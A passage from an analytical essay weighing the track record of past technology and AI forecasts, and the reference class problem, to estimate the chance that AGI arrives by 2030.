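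*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) has the best-known results. It counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2000, it had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. This means a successful forecast had a lateness ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Of the pioneers' forecasts above, only the Human Genome Project's clearly passes, and only if one ignores the gaps. Von Braun's is borderline if one uses the later end of his range.

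According to the summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), about 38 or 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The success rate fell even though the rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error. A twenty-year forecast could be six years out and still count as a success.

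Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. This is the most important result for generalizing from the 1958 forecasts, because it contradicts the common belief that technology always arrives late. However, no one can measure a forecast's error in years if the event never happened, so the even split is little evidence about technologies that failed altogether, which histories of inventors also leave out.

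Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate overall, but the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. The finding about experts is close to the "right but early" reading of Simon and Newell's chess forecast.

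### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts made even further ahead scored much higher. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s authors. The sources ranged from a formal report for defence planners to an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

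The average score was 0.76. A technology scored 1 if, by 2020, a complete system somewhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental service, even if it was not in normal use. The two researchers chose this standard because armies often don't deploy a working weapon until they need it. The standard is reasonable for judging what engineers can do, but it leaves out many of the delays between a working machine and a useful product.

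The difference between 76% and 14% therefore comes partly from the scoring rules. Suppose an author wrote in 1995 that scout robots would exist in 2020, and an army had a working one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a complete success. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because the robot came after ten years instead of twenty-five. The 30% rule is the right one for judging a timeline, because coming fifteen years early is as much an error as fifteen years late.

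There are other reasons to treat 76% as an upper limit. The scorers were senior staff in the organisation that had been developing much of this technology, and they had to interpret vague wording. Nobody counted the technologies that arrived but that none of the five authors had predicted. However, the researchers made the scoring stricter by removing every "possibly" and "if research succeeds" and treating each statement as if its author had been certain. The list even includes contradictory predictions. One author expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020, while another expected none on any ground or air vehicle.

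As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. The 38 statements about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

Kott and Perconti found very few other checks on forecasts of more than 25 years. One covered a 1981 panel on mental health care, which predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen and the other nine would not. By 2011, the panel had been right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

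### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

The two people who disagree most about futurists' accuracy looked at similar kinds of forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer sceptics who say nobody can see that far ahead. In 2022 he commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

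Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction for predictions and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky gives these results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
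| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the successes are impressive, such as Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst on the predictions Arb rated as difficult, getting one right and sixteen wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people making casual guesses, and that serious forecasts about AI deserve more trust than such guesses.

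The study provides almost no evidence about timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were technological, difficult and clearly dated, and of these 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. That is better than the overall result, but changing two or three verdicts would alter it noticeably.

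Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too distant to score. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better. Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. But Luu picked these more successful forecasters from memory, already knowing that they had decent records, so the selection problem applies here too.

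Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores his predictions. His supporters claim that 86% were correct or nearly so, but Luu scored a list that one of them had cited as evidence and got 7%. The outside assessments that Karnofsky describes fall in between. In those assessments, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The futurist Andy Hines had estimated his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and was shocked when he reread Albright's paper.

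Kurzweil relied on trends, which Fye and colleagues found to be the most accurate method, but he exaggerated the trend in life expectancy and then assumed that it would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu points out that the actual rise was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that the trend was roughly straight or slowing down. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date when the rise would exceed a year annually, eighteen years later than he had first forecast.

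Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had scored. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence that a model can apply somebody's standard with little human work, not that the standard is right.

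### How much can anyone learn from these studies?

Hit rates from 3% to 76% are not useful as a base rate without a way to choose between them. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found little to learn from past long-range forecasts and gave seven reasons why.

The most common problem in checking forecasts is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate "reliable" had to be. Another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe Deep Blue or something that did not exist until decades later. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. Researchers checking a prediction of how many cities would have a million inhabitants in 2000 found two sources, but neither gave a figure for that year.

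Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and nobody knows how difficult their forecasts were. A prediction that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years will be right, but it takes no skill to make. To judge whether Kahn and Wiener's 45% was good, we would need to know how well an ordinary educated person would have done on the same hundred questions in 1967, and no one collected those answers.

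Another of Muehlhauser's reasons is that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. He adds that the studies were not experiments, so they cannot show why some forecasts did better. For example, trend-based forecasts may have been more accurate only because people use trends where good data exist, and those questions are easier. Finally, forecasters today may have training that earlier ones lacked, or may face different questions, so the old record may not apply to them.

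Open Philanthropy tried to improve on this work by paying Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, for a new study of at least 400 long-range forecasts. But the study wrongly treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly said that the United States would have a certain set of deep-space antennas in 1985, but the study marked it thirteen years wrong because the antennas had been there since 1972. Forecasts that something would not happen, such as that fusion would not become a significant source of energy by 2000, received a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

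Better evidence requires people to write down precise forecasts with probabilities and then wait. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from political experts from the 1980s onwards. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined less on longer forecasts than people often suggest when they cite Tetlock's work as showing that expert forecasts are hardly better than chance after five years. The gap between the experts' probabilities and how often the events happened averaged about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years and about 16 on longer ones, mostly of three to five years.

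In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. These were political forecasts, so they do not show how accurate forecasts of new technologies are. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, an American intelligence research programme, planned for about 10,000 specialists to forecast some 1,000 scientific and technical events a year. But it was due to run only from June 2013 to June 2015, which is too short to test a ten-year forecast.

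Muehlhauser's criticisms are strongest against the overall hit rates. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the same people scored both groups of forecasts by the same rule. If Albright's judges were too generous, they were presumably generous about aerospace as well as computers. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others, and in both Fye's results and Kurzweil's record, accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Easier questions could explain part of computing's advantage, but a forecast backed by a measured trend would still deserve more trust.

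The 30% rule is still the best available measure of timing error, because it is the only one here that treats early and late arrivals alike over a large and varied collection of forecasts. On the record that Fye and colleagues found, a technology forecast to arrive in ten years has a little under a 40% chance of arriving between seven and thirteen years from now. If the misses split evenly, it has about a 30% chance of arriving sooner and a 30% chance of arriving later. The last figure should be somewhat higher, and the others lower, to allow for technologies that never work. Both a five-year wait and a forty-year wait, like the one for chess, are easily consistent with this record.

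## Which past forecasts are the right comparison for a forecast made in 2026?

A forecast of AGI made in 2026 is a forecast about a new technology, about general intelligence and about where current AI trends lead, and past forecasts on these three subjects have very different records. A little under 40% of technology forecasts for the following ten years came true at roughly the right time. None of the founders' forecasts of general intelligence did. AI reached four of the five test scores that forecasters had predicted for the end of 2025. The base rate for AGI therefore depends largely on which of these records is used.

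### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn gave a classic example of the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics apply to him, and neither gives him a reason to ignore the other.

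Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named this the problem of the reference class, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. But narrower classes have fewer members. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy there is 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

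The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the problem. In his view, each of the main interpretations of probability either has its own version of the problem or gives people no guidance about what to believe. He thinks every probability is relative to some description of the case, so there is no single correct chance that Smith, who still has to decide whether to go to Madeira, will benefit from the trip.

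Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make thousands of similar predictions and can check which classes work best on average. The arrival of AGI is a single case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case.

### Reference class tennis

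The same problem has stalled arguments about AI for at least twenty years. On the forum LessWrong, a user called taw compared the belief that AI will suddenly transform the world with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put the success rate of those earlier beliefs at 0%. The economist Robin Hanson compared an AI transformation with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. He projected from these that the next change would make the economy double every week or two.

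Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called this exchange "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he offered a third comparison, with the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, which would suggest that anyone expecting business as usual is far too conservative. He did not think this comparison was better than the others. He objected that people would know which comparison was right only after the event, when they no longer needed it.

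Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for some questions. In one experiment, students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. The outside view works in this case because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. He thought AI was too unlike the cases people compared it with for this to work, and he particularly objected to people who chose a comparison class and then treated further argument as a sign of bias.

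Hanson replied that this was unfair to him, since he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought comparisons should use categories that had already proved useful elsewhere. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't settle much here, because "forecasts by AI pioneers" and "forecasts from measured trends" are both ordinary categories.

In a 2005 email exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested getting around the problem by collecting every prediction of an event that the forecaster had insisted was unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Another objected that if a reference class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

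People still disagree about which comparison is right. Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the underlying dispute is whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that it is, and compared it with electricity, the car and the internet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that such comparisons will then no longer apply. In Epoch AI's review of models of AI timelines, those based on comparisons with the past tended to give later dates than those based on how AI works.

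Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, points out that people stop arguing over which reference class to use once they have a model that explains the cases. By 1990, for example, forecasters could plot chess programs' ratings against time and didn't need to argue about whether the programs were more like aeroplanes or fusion reactors. Nobody has a comparable model for AGI. But Armstrong makes an exception for arguments about human bias, which can apply across very different subjects because the same kind of mind is making the forecasts. If researchers tend to be too hopeful about their own work, that tendency is relevant in 2026 however much the technology has changed.

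### Does AGI have a usable reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor take the most sceptical position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say reference classes vary in how well they predict. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to predict this way, but Tetlock defends using reference classes even for these. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, yet it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

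Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much harder to compare with past events than anything Tetlock discusses. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because none of these helps us predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also doubt that a forecaster's record on other subjects helps. For example, an excellent record of predicting elections would not be a good reason to believe someone's forecast that aliens will land within a year.

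This is persuasive about extinction, which has never happened to us and which nobody could study afterwards. It is less persuasive about the arrival of AGI. Researchers have set themselves hugely ambitious goals before, and some of them succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that past breakthroughs can offer qualitative lessons. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to them that putting probabilities on unique events is still useful, including for policy. (Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus.)

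The usual answer is to combine several weak reference classes. When asked how to choose a class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large projects. He guessed that Flyvbjerg would say to pick more than one, and that if their statistics disagree, "you need to do some more thinking" (Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting an Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman*, 2023). Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends weighting each class by its relevance, then adjusting the result for known details of the case. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others.

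Davidson did this for AGI, and Hájek was one of the reviewers. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the chance of AGI by 2036 that each class suggested before Davidson allowed for the rapid growth of AI research:

- ambitious goals of well-funded scientific fields: at least 1% (most weight);
- technologies that transformed work and society: at most 9% (some weight);
- other exciting technologies now under development: at most 9% (little weight);
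- well-known mathematical conjectures: 6% (least weight).

Davidson settled on 4%. The classes agree fairly well, but partly because all of them ignore what AI can already do. The weights came from judgement, and the reviewers suggested many other classes.

Nobody knows how to choose the right weights for different reference classes. One reader of Manheim's essay offered $100 for a solution by the end of the following year. Manheim replied that better weights weren't the solution, and that a forecaster needs some understanding of causes before reference classes become useful. The next best approach is to identify which features of forecasts have affected their accuracy in the past, and compare the forecasts of 1958 and 2026 on each.

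### Five tests of likeness

Simon and Newell's 1958 forecasts looked ten years ahead. People with short timelines expect AGI within about five years, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in about one. Shorter forecasts have generally been more accurate, which favours the 2026 forecasts. It favours the AGI forecasts only slightly, because Fye and colleagues put all forecasts of up to ten years in one group, which would just include those from 1958.

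In 1957 Simon and Newell had no measured trend, such as a series of chess ratings, on which to base their forecasts. They had only first demonstrations, such as a few chess programs that played badly. Forecasters now have several measured trends. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also describe METR's "time horizon", which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

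This is the biggest difference between the two dates, but trends can end. Clock speeds rose with each generation of computer chips for decades, then stopped rising around 2004 because the chips leaked too much current and got too hot. A researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the chip industry's planning reports and found that the reports described these obstacles years ahead and with good timing. The industry also understood chips much better than anyone understands intelligence. Yet editions from 2001 to 2005 still contained speed targets that turned out far too high.

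**Has the forecaster learned from earlier forecasts?** Simon and Newell could not have, because nobody had yet made dated forecasts about AI and seen them fail. Today's forecasters get regular corrections. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, helped write *AI 2027* in 2025, and has had both checked against events.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the accuracy of this record depends on the subject. The 2021 essay correctly predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots and then agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps. Similarly, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by the middle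 of 2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still competing with one another.

Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that nobody can forecast these by extrapolating a trend. A forecaster could be right about what engineers can build and still get the date of AGI wrong because a conflict over Taiwan cut off the chip supply or voters demanded a halt. The evidence is thin, mainly one man's hits and misses, some of which he judged himself. It fits the wider record, in which forecasts of test scores have been better than forecasts of machines replacing workers. But forecasters can't learn whether their dates for AGI are any good from how well they predicted test scores.

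**What does the forecaster gain from optimism?** Simon and Newell were promoting their own young field, but far more money is at stake now. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year in 2025, and note that the companies investing the most often make the boldest claims. Each company may be spending partly because it fears falling behind the others, and bold forecasts help it raise the money, so the spending doesn't prove that the companies believe what they say.

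Independent forecasters don't sell AI, but they aren't a random sample of people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that believing AI can change the world is a common reason for becoming an AI researcher, and that people worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Judged by incentives, the forecasts of 2026 deserve no more trust than those of 1958, and company leaders' forecasts probably deserve less.

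**Is it about one task or general ability?** Unlike a chess match, AGI has no rules, winner or date. An AI system also has to be good at nearly everything to qualify, so one weakness could delay AGI for years. A forecast of AGI should therefore be compared with the forecasts of general ability by Simon, Good and Minsky, not with the 1958 forecasts. This comparison is less favorable, because the forecasts of general ability all failed. A superhuman AI researcher falls somewhere between a single task and general ability.

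Overall, a forecast of AGI made in 2026 has better evidence behind it than the chess forecast had and a much harder target.

### Predictions and project plans

Some early statements about AI were plans, and it may be fairer to compare them with other plans. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop asked for ten people and two months, and included a budget. People who write such proposals often start with the time and money they can get and fit the work to them, so it is not surprising when the work takes longer. Simon and Newell's 1957 statement that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 was a forecast rather than a plan, since nobody had a budget and a schedule for producing one.

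Several forecasts made in 2026 are closer to plans. In January, according to Sarma and colleagues, Dario Amodei predicted that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel prizewinners in several fields within one or two years. His own company is trying to build those models. Big projects usually run late, but many finish.

The right comparison depends on what AGI requires. If it only requires bigger versions of current systems, the Moon landing is a good comparison. That was an enormous undertaking, but engineers mostly had to do known things on a much larger scale, and they met President Kennedy's deadline. If AGI requires a new idea, fusion is a better comparison, because it required physicists to solve problems they didn't yet understand. In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled fusion and that commercial power was two decades away,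 and within months he had to withdraw the first claim. Sarma and colleagues call whether AGI requires a new idea arguably the central disagreement about when it will arrive. Choosing a comparison can't settle that disagreement, because the choice depends on it.

### What five classes imply for 2030

Suppose a forecaster says at the end of 2026 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, four years away. The last column below gives a rough chance that the forecaster is right, judging by one class alone.

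| Class | Record | Likeness to the 2026 forecast | AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pioneers' dated forecasts, 1957–1970 | None of ten clearly on time; chess took about 4 times as long as predicted | Some had the same goal; no trends, no feedback | 8% |
| Ambitious research goals (Davidson) | About 1 in 300 in the first year | Same ambition; ignores current AI | 1% |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38% within 30% of the predicted wait | Similar horizon; mostly narrower goals | 40% |
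| *AI 2027*'s measurable quantities | 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted | Same trends; easier to measure than AGI | 31% |
| One-year forecasts of AI test scores | Four of five reached on time | Same trends; much shorter and narrower | 71% |

The figures for the pioneers and the test scores come from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/12 for none out of ten and 5/7 for four out of five. The ten are the four 1958 forecasts, Simon's later one, four by Good and one by Minsky. The second row uses Davidson's formula with 70 years of failure. For technology forecasts in general, early and late errors were about equally common, so half of the predicted technologies should arrive by their date, and the calculation assumes that a further one in five never arrives. The calculation for *AI 2027* multiplies the four years by 1.4 and assumes a two in three chance that the true wait is within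 a factor of two of the result.

Different assumptions would change every row. For example, the errors in the ten pioneer forecasts were related, because a few optimistic men made all of them. If the ten count as only about 1.2 independent forecasts, as the correlation formula implies when r is 0.8, the 8% becomes 31%. Only Davidson's row doesn't depend on someone having forecast AGI for 2030. The others all start from a forecaster's date and estimate how far to trust it.

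The answers run from 1% to 71%, and Flyvbjerg supposedly advises more thinking when answers disagree this much. A weighted average at least shows what the disagreement depends on. Equal weights on all five classes give 30%. Two other sets of weights are defensible. A sceptic might put 40% of the weight on ambitious research goals, 30% on the pioneers, and 15%, 10% and 5% on the remaining three in the table's order, which gives 15%. Someone impressed by recent trends might put 5% on each of the first two classes, 20% on technology forecasts, 40% on *AI 2027* and 30% on test scores, which gives 42%.

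The rows with high probabilities contribute most of the total in any such mixture. With equal weights, a reader who thought the pioneers' record ruled out AGI by 2030 could change its 8% to zero, and the result would fall by less than two percentage points. Removing the test scores would lower it from 30% to 20%. The pioneers' record therefore affects the result mostly by taking weight from other classes. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the test scores to the pioneers lowers the result by about six points.

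The weights should also change as time passes. Davidson multiplied the weight of each rule by the probability it had given to what happened. If someone starts with equal weights and 2030 ends without AGI, the class of test scores, which gave that outcome only a 29% chance, should fall from a fifth of the total weight to about 8%, while ambitious research goals should rise to about 28%. That person will trust the trends much less in 2031 than today, unless other evidence supports them by then.
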